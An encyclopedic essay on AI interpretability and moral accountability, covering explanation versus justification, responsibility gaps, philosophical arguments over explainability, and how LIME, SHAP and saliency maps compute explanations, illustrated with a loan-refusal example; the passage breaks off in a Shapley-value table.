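# Interpretability, ethical review and moral accountability for AI decisions

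## What an explanation of an AI decision is, and what accountability asks of it

Interpretability is how well a person can understand the way an artificial intelligence (AI) model turns its inputs into its outputs. It has become a public question because models now help to decide who gets a loan, a job interview, bail or a place in a health programme, and even the people who built a model often cannot follow how it reached a given result. Explainable AI is the research field that tries to make such systems understandable. Its aims are partly moral and legal, since many of its supporters hold that people who can see how a system came to a decision can trace responsibility for it to someone. *The Conflict Between Explainable and Accountable Decision-Making Algorithms* (Lima, Grgić-Hlača and colleagues, 2022) cites a study of AI ethics guidelines worldwide in which explainability, together with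 related notions such as transparency, was the most prominent principle. Explanations also matter to ethical review, which is the examination of a system or a decision, before or after use, for wrongs such as discrimination.

Suppose a woman applies to a lender for a loan. The lender runs her details (income, debts, years in her job, postcode) through a model that another company built from the lender's records of past loans. The model returns a low score, the lender refuses the loan, and a loan officer signs the letter. The model never received her ethnicity, but her postcode correlates with ethnicity in the lender's data because nearly everyone who lives there belongs to one minority. She would have got the loan with the same finances and a different address. The company that built the model is the developer, the lender is the deployer (many studies write "user"), and the applicant is the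 decision subject.

People will want to know different things about this refusal. The applicant may ask what the decision depended on, and her lawyer will ask whether it was acceptable for a loan to depend on that. A regulator reviewing the file a year later may care more about who could have prevented the refusal: the developer who left the postcode in, the manager who bought the model without checking its refusals by neighbourhood, or the officer who signed. Somebody also has to settle who must answer to the applicant, who may not be the person who could have prevented the refusal. A technician can in principle find out what the decision depended on by examining the model, but no measurement of the model settles whether that dependence was acceptable. Deciding who could have prevented the refusal, or who must answer for it, requires knowing what the people involved knew, what they could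 have done, and what positions they hold.

### Kinds of explanation

A post-hoc explanation is an account of a decision, produced afterwards by a method separate from the process that made the decision. Feature attribution, one of many such methods, gives each input a number for its share in the output. For the refused loan, the postcode should rank at or near the top if the method works well. A counterfactual explanation states how the input would have had to differ for the decision to change. For this applicant, that could be a different postcode or an income higher by some amount, and both can be true of the same refusal. A lender who tells her only about income has said nothing false but has left out the postcode. Lima and colleagues mention, among the standing criticisms of the field, that whoever designs the explanation controls what the decision subject learns.

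If the lender had given the application to a language model, the model's chain of thought, which is the intermediate reasoning it writes before its answer, would be another candidate explanation. It reads like a set of reasons, but that alone does not show that the model reached its answer in the way the text describes. An explanation is faithful when it matches what produced the decision. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) states that post-hoc techniques for explaining complex models estimate which inputs influenced the output, that the estimate does not always match the model's internal workings, and that people may place too much confidence in it.

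An inherently interpretable model avoids the difficulty by being simple enough for a person to follow its whole computation. Suppose the lender had used a scorecard that gave the applicant 30 points for income and 15 for her years in the job, took off 20 for the postcode, and required 40 for approval. She has 25. She or her lawyer can redo the sum on paper and see that without the deduction she would have had 45. The model is its own explanation, so nobody has to check a second method against it. Lima and colleagues' standard is that a person can simulate the model, explain each of its parts, and follow it through to the decision. They add that even a linear regression, the textbook example, meets this standard only if it is not needlessly complex. A scorecard with four hundred lines would be no use to the applicant. Even the short one does not show that the postcode stands in for ethnicity,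 and someone would have to look up who lives there to find that out.

Causal transparency is knowledge of what produced a decision, tested by changing parts of the process and observing the result. The simplest test is to change only the postcode and run the model again. If the score jumps, it depended on the postcode. A counterfactual explanation found this way is already a small piece of causal knowledge, but one found using a simplified copy of the model is a guess until someone tries it on the original. A tester can also disable the part of the model that carries the postcode's influence, or delete the postcode column from the training data and retrain the model. These tests can give different answers. The retrained model might refuse the same woman because the branch where she banks carries much the same information as her address. The original refusal would then have depended on the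 postcode, even though deleting the postcode would not have prevented it. The first test is enough to answer the applicant's question about her refusal, but someone who wants to know what the developer could have done differently needs the result of the retraining.

### Explanation and justification

Suppose the tests leave no doubt and the lender writes to the applicant that it refused her because of her postcode. This truthfully explains the refusal but does not justify it, because a justification is an account of why a decision was right or permissible. *The Case Against Explainability* (2023), a work on reason-giving in law, adopts Malgieri's distinction that explaining a decision means identifying the main factors that led to it, while justifying it means also showing why it is the right and just one. On that account, an explanation is one part of a justification. The lender would still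 have to show, for instance, that the postcode predicts default over and above the applicant's own finances, that the law lets lenders use it, and that it could not have used a less harmful input instead. A list of input weights, however accurate, shows none of this. *Beyond Post-hoc Explanation* (2026) describes a similar limit in post-hoc methods, which identify the inputs that influenced a prediction but leave open whether the reasoning behind it is defensible by any explicit standard.

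The difference between an explanation and a justification is easy to miss in ordinary speech, because people use "why" to ask for both. The philosopher Angela Smith gives an example in *Attributability, Answerability, and Accountability* (2012). "Why are you so short?" can only be a request for an explanation, since it makes no sense to demand that people justify their height. Someone who asks "Why did you refuse me?" usually wants a justification as well as an account of the mechanism.

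A justification can also be sound without explaining the decision. Suppose the lender learns a week after refusing the applicant that she had left a large debt off the form. That would have been a good reason to refuse her, but it played no part in the refusal. If the lender gave it as the reason in a letter, it would be defending the outcome but misreporting how it came about.

*The Case Against Explainability* quotes the legal scholar Frederick Schauer's observation that a reason for a particular decision normally invokes a rule or principle broader than the decision. A lender that gives an applicant's postcode as its reason for refusing a loan thereby commits itself to counting that postcode against everyone who lives there. A reviewer can then ask whether the lender really applies that rule and whether any lender should apply it.

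### Accountability to a forum

In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), Mark Bovens, a Dutch professor of public administration, defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor must explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgment, and the actor may face consequences. The forum can be a person, such as a superior or a journalist, or a body, such as a court, a parliament or an audit office. Bovens had European Union officials in mind, but work on algorithmic accountability typically follows his definition, according to a survey by Maranke Wieringa cited in *Designing Accountable Systems* (2021).

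The definition requires the actor to be under an obligation, formal or informal, so a company that publishes whatever it likes about its model is not yet giving an account. Such obligations often apply only once some condition is met. In most discrimination cases, according to *Accountability of AI Under the Law* (2017), the plaintiff must bring some evidence of intentional bias before the defendant has to offer a competing explanation, and an applicant who has seen only a refusal letter may have no such evidence. The forum must also be able to ask questions, so a one-way statement is not enough. Finally, the actor must face possible consequences. Bovens agrees with those who think that without the possibility of a sanction there is only a non-committal exchange of information, but he prefers the word "consequences" because many ombudsmen obtain redress even though they cannot formally punish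 anyone.

Transparency alone does not amount to accountability. Bovens treats open government as an important prerequisite because it can give forums the information they need. But a lender could publish its whole scorecard online without any particular body ever examining it. *LAAF* (2026), a framework for applications built on large language models, also distinguishes accountability from transparency and explainability.

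The actor must also explain more than the model's output. A forum examining the refused loan would want to know how the model arrived at the score, why the lender bought the model, what checks the lender ran and who read the results. An explanation of the score answers only the first of these questions. *Introduction: An Interactionist View of Accountability* quotes a broader description by Olsen, in which accountability involves not only establishing facts and assigning causality but also formulating standards, applying them to the conduct and to the reasons given, and having the means to sanction.

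The actor who gives the account has to be a person or an organisation, not the model itself. *Can AI be Accountable?* (Kun, 2025) applies a shortened form of the definition, in which a forum can request information, discuss it with the agent and impose sanctions, and concludes that today's AI fails it in too many cases. *Follow the Norm* (Nguyen, Kok-Shun and colleagues, 2026) states that AI systems lack the legal personhood a real actor needs. It treats the system as a "proxy actor" whose written rationales auditors can inspect, and stresses that this is a device for auditing, not a claim about moral agency.

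It is often hard to say who in an organisation should answer for a decision. Bovens discusses this under its existing name, the problem of many hands. So many people handle a policy that outsiders cannot tell who contributed what. He lists four ways in which forums deal with the problem. They can hold the organisation liable as a single body, call the person at the top to answer for everyone below, make any one member answer for the whole, or judge each individual by their own contribution. Bovens finds the last of these morally the most adequate. In the loan case it would also require the most information. The forum would need to know who chose the inputs, who tested the model and who saw the results, and inspecting the model would reveal little of that.

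### Responsibility, blame and the responsibility gap

Bovens describes a social arrangement, while moral philosophers ask what makes a person a fitting target of blame, whether or not any forum exists. Blame here is the judgment that someone is at fault for a wrong or a harm. David Shoemaker argued in *Attributability, Answerability, and Accountability* (2011) that "responsible" covers three distinct conceptions. He developed them in a later book, *Responsibility from the Margins*, and Talbert (2016) sets them out in a review of that book. They could be applied to a manager at the lender who knew about the postcode and kept it in the model.

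- Attributability concerns her character. If keeping the postcode shows her to be callous, disdain is a fitting response.
- Answerability concerns her judgment. One can ask her why she kept the postcode instead of dropping it, and disapprove if her reasons are poor. She must have been capable of weighing reasons on both sides.
- Accountability concerns her regard for other people. If she slighted the applicants, their anger is fitting, provided that she is capable of seeing the matter from their side.

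Shoemaker and Bovens therefore mean different things by accountability. A company can satisfy Bovens's definition, which requires a forum and an obligation, but it is hard to see how it could satisfy Shoemaker's, which requires a capacity for empathy and no forum.

Smith argues that there is one conception of moral responsibility, not three. In her view, being morally responsible for something means being open in principle to a demand to justify it, which is answerability. Shoemaker had contrasted a husband who disappoints his wife with her least favourite flowers every anniversary and one who enrages his wife by having affairs. Smith replies that both husbands are answerable in the same way and that only the seriousness of their failings differs.

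The useful part of this exchange for AI decisions is the idea of answerability, which means being the person from whom others can properly demand reasons. *Answerability Without Answers* (2014) specifies that the reasons must at least purport to justify the action, so a printout of input weights would not count as an answer. A person can owe an answer without deserving blame. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) describes a person who must answer for a shortfall in the instructions she gave an AI system, but whom it would be unfair to blame because the shortfall came from ignorance that nobody could reasonably have expected her to cure. Someone who owes an answer can ordinarily end the matter by justifying or excusing what happened, but if she can do neither, she is exposed to blame.

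A machine may also cause harm when no person meets the conditions for being responsible. Andreas Matthias named this the responsibility gap. *The responsibility gap* (Matthias 2004) begins with ordinary machines. Whoever operates one according to its manual accepts responsibility for the results, but if the machine departs from its specification, the manufacturer is responsible. In his example, the owner of a candle is responsible if it burns the house down in normal use, and the manufacturer is responsible if it explodes. Both rules rest on the principle that responsibility requires control, meaning that a person must know the particular facts surrounding her action and be able to decide freely among the alternatives in light of those facts. Matthias thus counts knowledge as part of control, while later writers often list the two as separate conditions.

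Machines that learn disrupt the arrangement. Matthias imagines an adaptive lift that strands an executive on the 34th floor for half an hour, so that he misses a meeting and a lot of money is lost. The lift had changed its own settings during use, and the manufacturer could not have predicted or prevented the delay. Proof that such lifts perform well on average does not help, since it gives no control over the particular case. Opacity makes the problem worse, because people can read and correct the rules of an older expert system but can only use a neural network's responses to test inputs to infer what it has learned. Matthias also attributes the problem to learning during use, the speed of some machines, and the distance between a machine and its maker. He concludes that society must either give up such machines, which he thinks unrealistic, or face the responsibility gap.

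Whether the refused loan falls into this gap depends on the details. If the developer chose to include the postcode, and a routine check of refusals by neighbourhood would have exposed the pattern, somebody could have predicted and prevented the harm, so there is no gap on Matthias's conditions. If the model went on learning after the lender installed it, and the same pattern emerged from a hundred harmless-looking inputs, the case is closer to that of the lift.

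Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021), in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, argue that there are at least four gaps and that Matthias described only one, the culpability gap, in which nobody can legitimately be blamed. In a moral accountability gap, people cannot explain their own decisions to one another, as when a doctor cannot tell a patient the reasons for a diagnosis that came from an opaque system. A public accountability gap arises when citizens cannot get an explanation from a public agency. An active responsibility gap arises when the people who design or use a system are not aware of their duty to prevent harm, or are not able or motivated to fulfil it. A large bureaucracy can produce any of these gaps without a machine that learns. If the loan officer who signed the letter cannot tell the applicant why the lender refused her, there is a moral accountability gap,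 even if it later turns out that someone else is plainly to blame for the postcode.

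## Philosophical arguments on whether responsibility requires an explanation

A loan officer who does not know why a model gave an applicant a low score cannot explain the refusal to the applicant. Baum, Mantel, Schmidt and Speith (2022) argue that the officer may also escape blame for the refusal, because she does not know what she is doing when she signs it. They use "responsibility" to mean liability to blame, and their argument has four steps.

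1. Closing a responsibility gap often requires a "human in the loop", a person who receives the system's recommendation and makes the final decision herself.
2. That person is responsible for what she does only if she is in a position to know what she is doing. Philosophers call this the epistemic condition, or knowledge condition.
3. Without an explanation of the recommendation, she is often not in that position.
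4. Explanations that state the system's reasons serve her best.

In their example, a hiring manager named Herbert uses a system that ranks applicants. The system ranks April, a Black woman, low because of her race and gender. Herbert follows the ranking and rejects her.

### Why a person should make the final decision

Baum and colleagues give two reasons for wanting somebody to blame. First, a manager who expects to be blamed for a discriminatory decision has an incentive to decide carefully. Second, April has a claim in justice to somebody she can blame. They compare her with Berta, the victim of a natural disaster, who has nobody to be angry with. But people built, bought and ran the system that harmed April, so it seems wrong for her to have nobody to be angry with either.

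If the system rejected April on its own, a person could at most be held indirectly responsible, for an earlier fault that led to the rejection, such as careless testing. Baum and colleagues think there will often be no such fault. Many people contribute to a system, and perhaps none of them could have foreseen this output. Developers often lack data on the characteristics they would need to test for, such as sexual orientation, and the overall statistics can look fine while a small group does badly. The system may even be the least biased one anybody could have built. Its makers would then have done nothing wrong, although April would still have been wronged. A person who sees the recommendation and can overrule it is a much more obvious candidate for blame.

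They do not claim this for every decision. A self-driving car may leave no time to hand over control, and if it is much safer than human drivers, accepting the gap may be the better choice.

The argument for a human in the loop applies only where nobody was at fault earlier. In the refused loan case, whoever skipped the routine check of refusals by neighbourhood is already open to blame, whether or not an officer signs the letter. Adding a person can also make decisions worse, since someone who can overrule a system can overrule it when it is right. *Accuracy is not all you need!* (Buijsman, 2026) cites an experiment by Schemmer and colleagues in which people judged whether hotel reviews were deceptive. Their AI adviser was right 86% of the time, but people scored 55.5% without it and 53.9% with it, because those who had it kept their own answer in 72% of disagreements. A firm that puts Herbert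 in the loop so that April has someone to blame might therefore wrong more applicants.

### What the person must know

Suppose a woman turns on a light and, through a freak combination of circumstances, electrocutes her neighbour. She is not to blame for electrocuting him, because she knew she was turning on the light but had no way of knowing that she was also electrocuting him. Similarly, Herbert knows that he is rejecting April, but if an accreditation gives him good reason to think the system is unbiased, he cannot know that he is discriminating against her. Baum and colleagues conclude that in that case he is not to blame for the discrimination.

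An explanation that named April's race would change this at once. If the system relied on proxies for race, the explanation would be less obvious and might list her college, hobbies and zip code. Herbert might recognise the college as historically Black and then check how the system rates candidates with otherwise similar profiles. He need not be certain, because Baum and colleagues require only that he could now know that following the recommendation may well be discriminatory.

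Other information could put Herbert in the same position. An auditor might find, without looking inside the system, that it ranks Black women below comparable candidates. Krishnan, one of the critics of explainability whom Buijsman discusses, argues more generally that statistics on outcomes are enough to identify bias. But Herbert is deciding about April, and the audit would not show whether the bias had affected her. An explanation has an advantage here if it is faithful.

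Not knowing how a system reached its output does not always excuse the person who relies on it. In *Artificial Intelligence, Responsibility Attribution, and a Relational Justification of Explainability*, Coeckelbergh (2019) traces the knowledge condition to Aristotle, who includes the instrument a person is using among the things he may be ignorant of. A judge who relies on a risk score without knowing how the system produced it is ignorant of his instrument in this sense. Coeckelbergh regards this as at least a morally problematic overreliance, and possibly a blameworthy attempt to offload responsibility. Baum and colleagues avoid the difficulty by stipulating that Herbert's system is accredited. A manager without that assurance could well be to blame for his ignorance, and then there would be no responsibility gap for an explanation to close.

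### When the person and the system disagree

Baum and colleagues then suppose that Herbert disagrees with the system's ranking. He has gone through the top ten applications himself and placed April among the best three. She has more relevant experience than most, great grades from Yale, a useful foreign language and a period of work abroad. The system leaves her out of its top three. Herbert's reasons are good but not conclusive, and he knows that even an accredited system can have hidden faults. Perhaps a bias has pushed April down. Or perhaps the system has detected that people with this combination of strengths soon leave for better jobs, which would be a reason not to hire her. Herbert cannot tell which is true, so his decision will be arbitrary either way. Even if he wanted to sabotage the company by hiring someone unsuitable, he would not know which choice would do that.

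Some reply that such disagreements between a person and the system are rare. Baum and colleagues respond with a dilemma. If the two agree, or if the person's own reasons are conclusive, the system's recommendation is pointless. If they disagree and the person's reasons are inconclusive, the recommendation could improve the decision, but without an explanation it deprives the person of the knowledge needed to be responsible for it.

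Both halves of the dilemma are open to challenge. If the system agrees with Herbert, its agreement gives him some support, as when a second doctor confirms a diagnosis. If they disagree, Herbert could compare track records. If the system has picked good managers much more often than he has, deferring to it is not arbitrary, even though he cannot say what it found in April's file. Durán and Jongsma defend this attitude in medicine, where they think a doctor can be justified in trusting a recommended chemotherapy dose because the algorithm behind it is reliable. Herbert can therefore pursue the company's goals without an explanation more competently than Baum and colleagues allow. But a system with a good overall record can still be biased against a small group, so he cannot tell from the record whether he would be treating April fairly by deferring.

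### Explanations that give reasons

Baum and colleagues distinguish normative reasons, which are facts that count for or against an action, from motivating reasons, which are the considerations on which someone acts. A person who eats spinach for its iron has a motivating reason but no corresponding normative one, because spinach is not a good source of iron. For a system, they define a motivating reason as any information that played the right part in determining the output, without assuming that the system literally reasons.

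A list of such reasons would let Herbert locate the disagreement. He and the system may differ over the facts, such as how much relevant experience April has, or they may accept the same facts but give them different roles. Suppose both have the information that April got into Yale because her mother bribed the school. The system stops counting Yale in April's favour and also counts the bribe against her, as evidence of poor integrity. Herbert also discounts Yale, but he counts the bribe in her favour because it suggests a rich and well-connected family. A counterfactual explanation would tell him only that the system would have recommended April if there had been no bribe. He could not tell from this whether the bribe cancelled the value of her degree, counted against her directly, or did both.

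An explanation can make Herbert responsible without ensuring that he decides well. He may read the system's reasons and still hire April for her connections. Baum and colleagues don't consider this a failure, because their aim is that someone can properly be blamed.

It is harder to say where the reasons would come from. The paper concedes that a neural network may have no reasoning process, or one that is hidden or that people could not grasp. It proposes building a simpler system that gives roughly the same recommendations for similar inputs and to which people can properly attribute reasons. But those reasons would belong to the simpler system. If it reaches the same ranking by a different route, Herbert will be settling his disagreement with the simpler system rather than with the neural network.

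### Arguments from the decision subject

Coeckelbergh argues that the person affected by a decision has a claim to an explanation, separate from the decision-maker's own need for one. A banker who cannot explain why the AI recommends refusing credit does not know what he is doing, and he also cannot answer the applicant who rightly asks him why. These failures can occur separately, since a banker who fully understood the recommendation but refused to discuss it would meet the knowledge condition and still wrong the applicant.

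Coeckelbergh thinks only people can really explain a decision, so an AI system needs only enough transparency to support them in doing so. They need not recount everything that contributed to the decision, because people ordinarily select what the listener wants and needs to know. He suggests asking those affected what that is. Where decisions are made too fast for anyone to give reasons, as in high-frequency trading, he thinks society should reconsider whether to allow so much automation.

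This leaves it unclear what would count as an adequate answer. A lender could tell the applicant that it follows the score because the score predicts defaults better than its officers did. That reason is meant to justify the refusal, but it doesn't explain how the model produced her score. Anyone who finds it inadequate needs a further claim about what lenders owe applicants.

Grant, Behrends and Basl (2023) observe in *What we owe to decision-subjects* that there is no widely accepted account of why transparent systems are morally preferable to opaque ones. They propose that decision-makers owe decision subjects duties of consideration, both epistemic and practical, which bear on what a decision-maker believes as well as what she does. Using an automated system sometimes violates these duties, and Grant and colleagues treat such violations as a weighty reason against opaque systems, though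 not a prohibition.

On a view like this, a lender could wrong an applicant who never asks for reasons. The reply about predicting defaults would be inadequate because it suggests that nobody at the lender had considered her. A defender of the lender might answer that a model given forty facts about her uses more information than a hurried officer would. The dispute is then about whether the lender considers her when its model processes her details.

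### Whether post-hoc explanations have ethical value

Baum and colleagues assume that a useful approximation of the system's reasons is available. Robbins (2025), in *When is Explainable AI Useful?*, thinks that post-hoc methods cannot produce explanations good enough for ethical purposes, so the explanations they do produce have no ethical value. He sorts outputs by whether anyone can check them. If an algorithm classifies a mole as cancerous, a biopsy can confirm or refute this, which gives the doctor as much control as an explanation could. But no test can show that an applicant was the best candidate for a job, since even a hire who does well may have displaced someone better. For outputs like this, which Robbins thinks include loan refusals, people must evaluate the considerations behind the output.

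Robbins thinks an explanation would be most welcome here but cannot be trusted. Machine learning is useful because it detects patterns that people cannot put into words, so any explanation in words is a translation that nobody can check against the original. He compares it to asking an outside committee to work out what a hiring committee had in mind from the applications and the eventual hire, without speaking to its members. An explanation that listed race would alert the user, but a model is more likely to rely on proxies, and some of these will be combinations of features that nobody would recognise as proxies.

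The point about checking works best for positive results. If the algorithm classifies a mole as harmless, the doctor may not order a biopsy, and so has reason to want an explanation before sending the patient home. People can test a translation of the unreadable language without reading the original, by changing the features that the explanation names and running the model again.

Robbins also weakens his conclusion by conceding that an explanation could have scientific value if it directed researchers to an unsuspected feature of moles. He grants that the explanation need not match the model perfectly for this purpose, because the researchers would go on to test the idea. Herbert uses his explanation in the same way when he notices the zip code and compares similar candidates. If an imperfect explanation can start a medical investigation, it is hard to see why it could never start an ethical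 one. But Robbins is right that an explanation without suspicious features does not assure us that the model is free of proxies. His remedy is to avoid black-box models wherever interpretability is required.

### Justifying a model without explaining it

Babic, Cohen and Savulescu (2026), in *Justifiability and AI*, share this low opinion of post-hoc methods but hold that people can do without them. The methods they criticise fit a simple model that is accurate only near a single decision, so the weights that explain why one applicant did not get a loan would not be the same for another. They call the result a rationalization. They think a right to a justification matters most to decision subjects, and that people can trust a reliable and justifiable model even if nobody can explain it.

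Like Baum and colleagues, they rely on the distinction between motivating and normative reasons, but they draw the opposite conclusion. Post-hoc methods are meant to reveal motivating reasons but fail to do so, while normative reasons can be given without any access to the model. An American appeals court, for example, assesses whether a trial judge's stated reasons are sound without trying to discover what actually motivated her. Patients trust paracetamol even though researchers still do not fully understand how it relieves pain. Understanding does not guarantee trust either. If an otherwise fair and transparent organ-allocation algorithm marked down patients who drive red sports cars, people who understood it would trust it less.

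Babic and colleagues discuss a patient, Tom, who is placed low in a queue for kidneys. To justify his place, they would ask how badly he needs the organ, how likely the transplant is to succeed, how long he can expect to live, and whether race played any part. In their extreme case, the first fifty patients are White, in their fifties and in poor health, and the other fifty are Black, in their twenties and healthy. Tom is Black and stands 57th. Babic and colleagues find it hard to see how anyone could justify this order, though they consider whether a random draw might.

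The analogy with the appeals court is imperfect because a black box, unlike a trial judge, does not produce a written opinion. Someone else must write one, and may cite a consideration that played no part in the decision. A judge's motives can also matter on appeal, and Babic and colleagues accept that evidence of a bribe would be relevant.

Another of their examples suggests that justification depends on some explanation after all. During a flu outbreak, a hospital treats the sickest patients first, and a Black patient turns out to be four times as likely as a White patient to go untreated. The rule still justifies the hospital's decisions if the White patients are sicker, but it may not if the hospital is failing to detect sickness in Black patients. To tell which is true, someone has to find out what produced the disparity. This requires an explanation of how the hospital selects its patients,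 but not necessarily of the inner workings of any model.

### Answering without explaining

Baum and colleagues worry that too few people are responsible, while Kiener, in *AI and Responsibility*, thinks that a great many are. In his view, a person is morally answerable for a harm if she caused it and had an obligation to guard against harm of that kind. He calls this strict answerability because it requires no fault. It also requires no foresight, so the knowledge condition does not apply.

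Kiener's model is a case from the philosopher Bernard Williams, in which a lorry driver runs over a child through sheer bad luck. It would be callous of the driver to treat the death as nothing to do with him. Kiener supports this with John Gardner's idea that a reason for doing something still applies after one fails to do it. A parent who does not take the children to the beach today ought to take them tomorrow, or at least apologise. Because the driver failed to avoid the accident, he owes the family an answer, which may be just that he did his best and the failure was beyond his control.

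With AI, many people are in the driver's position. Kiener imagines an engineer, Carol, whose software sometimes mistakes a gap in fog for a clear road and speeds the car up, and the car's owner, Dan, who has fitted tyres with less grip on wet surfaces. Neither the software error nor the tyres would have caused a crash alone. When the car skids, Carol and Dan are each answerable for the whole crash, because the other's contribution excuses neither of them. So are the testers, designers and regulators who contributed, although some may have a stronger obligation to answer than others.

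This conflicts less with Baum and colleagues than it seems to, because Kiener is writing about answerability and they are writing about blame. They conclude that April needs more than someone who is answerable: she should also be able to resent someone and call for sanctions. Kiener's driver deserves neither resentment nor sanctions. An answer like the driver's would also help a refused applicant less than the child's parents, because the parents already know how the child died, while the applicant still does not know why the lender refused her.

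Kiener distinguishes answerability from explainability, as the driver's short answer illustrates. But finding out who must answer can require detailed causal knowledge. In another of his cases, a glitch in Dan's settings makes the car accelerate, and a fault in Carol's backup system would have done the same if the glitch had not come first. Only Dan caused the acceleration, so only Dan must answer for it. Establishing this requires knowing whether the glitch or the fault made the car accelerate.

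### The objection that people are opaque too

Demands for explanation may hold machines to a standard that people do not meet. Buijsman cites London (2019), who points out that people explain their decisions imperfectly and that doctors have often used treatments without knowing why they work. If hospitals preferred explainable systems to more accurate ones, some diseases would go undiagnosed. Babic and colleagues add that our minds are much like black boxes, even to ourselves. Baum and colleagues instead use the comparison between people and machines to argue that simplified reasons should be good enough for machines, since the reasons people give for their actions are useful even though they simplify a far more complex process.

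The philosopher Uwe Peters has replied to comparisons of this kind that giving reasons often changes people's later behavior, because they tend to regulate their own thinking and conduct to fit what they said. A loan officer who tells one applicant that his debts were the problem is under some pressure to treat the next applicant's debts in the same way, and her colleagues can reproach her if she does not. Giving the reason therefore makes it more likely that she will actually decide on that basis. Software that attaches explanations to a model's outputs does not push the model's later outputs to fit those explanations, and users may wrongly expect the consistency they would expect from a person. The strength of this reply depends on how often people keep to their stated reasons. The pressure to be consistent also offers little protection against an officer who is unaware of her own bias.

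Buijsman answers London differently, arguing that other people can still assess an imperfect human explanation when they decide whether to agree. He adds that explaining takes effort, and that people would probably not bother if it did not improve their joint decisions. This is a plausible guess about why people give explanations, but it does not show that machine explanations would bring the same benefit.

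### Explaining the decision instead of the model

Buijsman sorts the wider debate into outcome-based and procedural arguments. London, Krishnan, and Durán and Jongsma argue from outcomes, judging a procedure by whether it leads to the right result often enough. They infer that a sufficiently accurate or reliable model needs no explanation. Procedural arguments would hold even if explanations made no difference to the outcomes. Vredenburgh argues that people need explanations to advocate for themselves, both in planning ahead and in contesting mistakes. Vaassen appeals to people's ability to shape their own lives, and Lazar to the legitimacy of the power that AI systems give to those who use them.

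Buijsman argues for explanations on the opponents' terms, by appealing to outcomes, which depend on the final decision. People can decide badly despite an accurate recommendation if they ignore it or stop thinking. He cites a study by Dell'Acqua in which 181 professional recruiters did worse, and put in less effort, with an AI that was 85% accurate than with one that was 75% accurate. Explanations could help people rely on a system when it is right, and contest and correct its mistakes. Buijsman admits that the evidence for the first benefit is limited, since common explanation methods have brought little or no improvement in experiments. He attributes this to the methods, which he thinks do not yet produce real understanding.

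A strict requirement to explain the model would rule out opaque systems in high-stakes decisions. Buijsman instead requires that a person can explain the decision, and he recommends separating that decision from the model's output. One system for suspected sepsis suggests hypotheses and further tests, and doctors base their diagnosis on the test results, which they understand. A health insurer described by Zerilli and colleagues uses a model to approve claims that score well and sends the rest to an employee, who judges them without AI assistance. That employee can explain any rejection to the customer.

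A lender could copy the insurer by automatically approving applications with high scores and passing the rest to an officer who never sees the score. The model would still determine who gets money at once and who has to wait for a human judgment. If nearly everyone in one postcode had to wait, the sorting could be unfair even if the officer's explanation of each refusal was true and complete.

This arrangement satisfies some of the arguments for explanation better than others. Baum and colleagues require an explanation of the system's recommendation only because Herbert receives a recommendation. If he judged April's application unaided, he would have to know only his own reasons. Coeckelbergh requires that a person be able to explain the decision, and he requires of the model only what she needs to do so. Kiener asks for an answer that may contain very little explanation, and Babic and colleagues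 ask for a moral defence of the decision or of the pattern it belongs to. The duties that Grant and colleagues describe fall on the decision-maker. An officer who considered the applicant might therefore fulfil them even if an opaque model had sorted the files, but one who merely signed off a score probably would not. Robbins's position is the most demanding where a model's output settles something that nobody can check, because people must then evaluate the considerations inside the model and need to be able to follow its workings.

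## Post-hoc explanations: how they are computed and what tests show about them

Baum and colleagues want Herbert to see an approximation of the system's reasons. Robbins doubts, as do Babic and colleagues, that any post-hoc method can supply one. Who is right depends partly on how the methods work. The best known are LIME, Shapley-value attribution (usually called SHAP, after the software that computes it), saliency maps and counterfactual explanations. Each explains a single decision by examining how the model's output changes when its input changes. But they vary the input in different ways and can give different explanations of the same refusal.

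A simplified loan model with two yes/no inputs, postcode and ethnicity, illustrates this. Postcode is 1 for the applicant's neighbourhood, and ethnicity is 1 for the minority she belongs to. Everyone in the neighbourhood belongs to the minority and nobody outside it does, so the two inputs always have the same value. Half the applicants have postcode 1, and the model refuses exactly those applicants. It does not use ethnicity to decide.

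### LIME and saliency maps

LIME fits a simple formula to the model's behaviour around one case. Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019), in *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, set out the procedure. The program makes many altered copies of the applicant's details, for instance by adding random noise to each value, and runs every copy through the model. It gives more weight to the copies that most resemble the real applicant. It then looks for the linear formula g that minimises

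Σ π(x′) [f(x′) − g(x′)]² + Ω(g)

where f is the model, x′ is an altered copy, π(x′) is its closeness to the applicant, and Ω(g) is the number of inputs that the formula uses. The first term rewards accuracy near the applicant and the second rewards brevity. The weights in the winning formula are the explanation.

If the copies vary postcode and ethnicity separately, the output is 1 whenever the postcode is 1, whatever the ethnicity. The formula "refusal = postcode" fits perfectly, so postcode gets a weight of 1 and ethnicity 0. A reviewer could use these weights to see which inputs mattered to the refusal and where to look first.

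Saliency maps are mostly used with images. The program computes the gradient, which is how quickly the model's output changes as each pixel gets slightly brighter or darker, and displays it as a heat map over the image. One variant, SmoothGrad, averages the gradient over many noisy copies of the image. Another, Integrated Gradients, averages it along a path from a baseline image, often plain black, to the real one, and multiplies the result by the difference between the two. A hospital might use such a map to check whether its X-ray model responds to a watermark, which should not affect the diagnosis. If it does, a forum can ask the developer to explain why nobody noticed the problem.

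The loan model has no useful gradient, because its output jumps from 0 to 1 when the postcode changes and is flat everywhere else. Günther, Szabados and colleagues point out in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (2025) that decision trees have the same problem, since their gradient is zero almost everywhere.

*Which Explanation Should I Choose?* examines eight popular methods, including LIME, a version of SHAP and several gradient methods, and shows that all of them approximate the model near one input. They differ only in how they define "near" and how they measure the approximation's error. Two of them can therefore give different explanations for the same refusal even when both are calculated correctly.

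### Shapley values

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a payoff among players who have cooperated to earn it. In SHAP the players are the inputs, and the payoff is the difference between the output for this applicant and the average output. The calculation starts from the average and reveals the applicant's inputs one at a time, measuring how much each changes the expected output. The change can depend on the order, so an input's Shapley value is its average change over all possible orders.

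The loan model refuses half the applicants, so its average output is 0.5. Its output for the refused applicant is 1, which leaves a difference of 0.5 to divide among the inputs. The division depends on what output to expect when only one input is known, such as the applicant's ethnicity but not her postcode, and there are two ways to estimate this. The calculation can fill in the postcode independently, by drawing from all applicants, and half the draws then produce a refusal. If it instead fills in the postcode conditionally, by drawing only from applicants of her ethnicity, every draw produces a refusal.

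| Known inputs | Expected output, missing inputs filled in independently | Expected output, missing inputs filled in conditionally |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Postcode only | 1 | 1 |
| Ethnicity only | 0.5 | 1 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |

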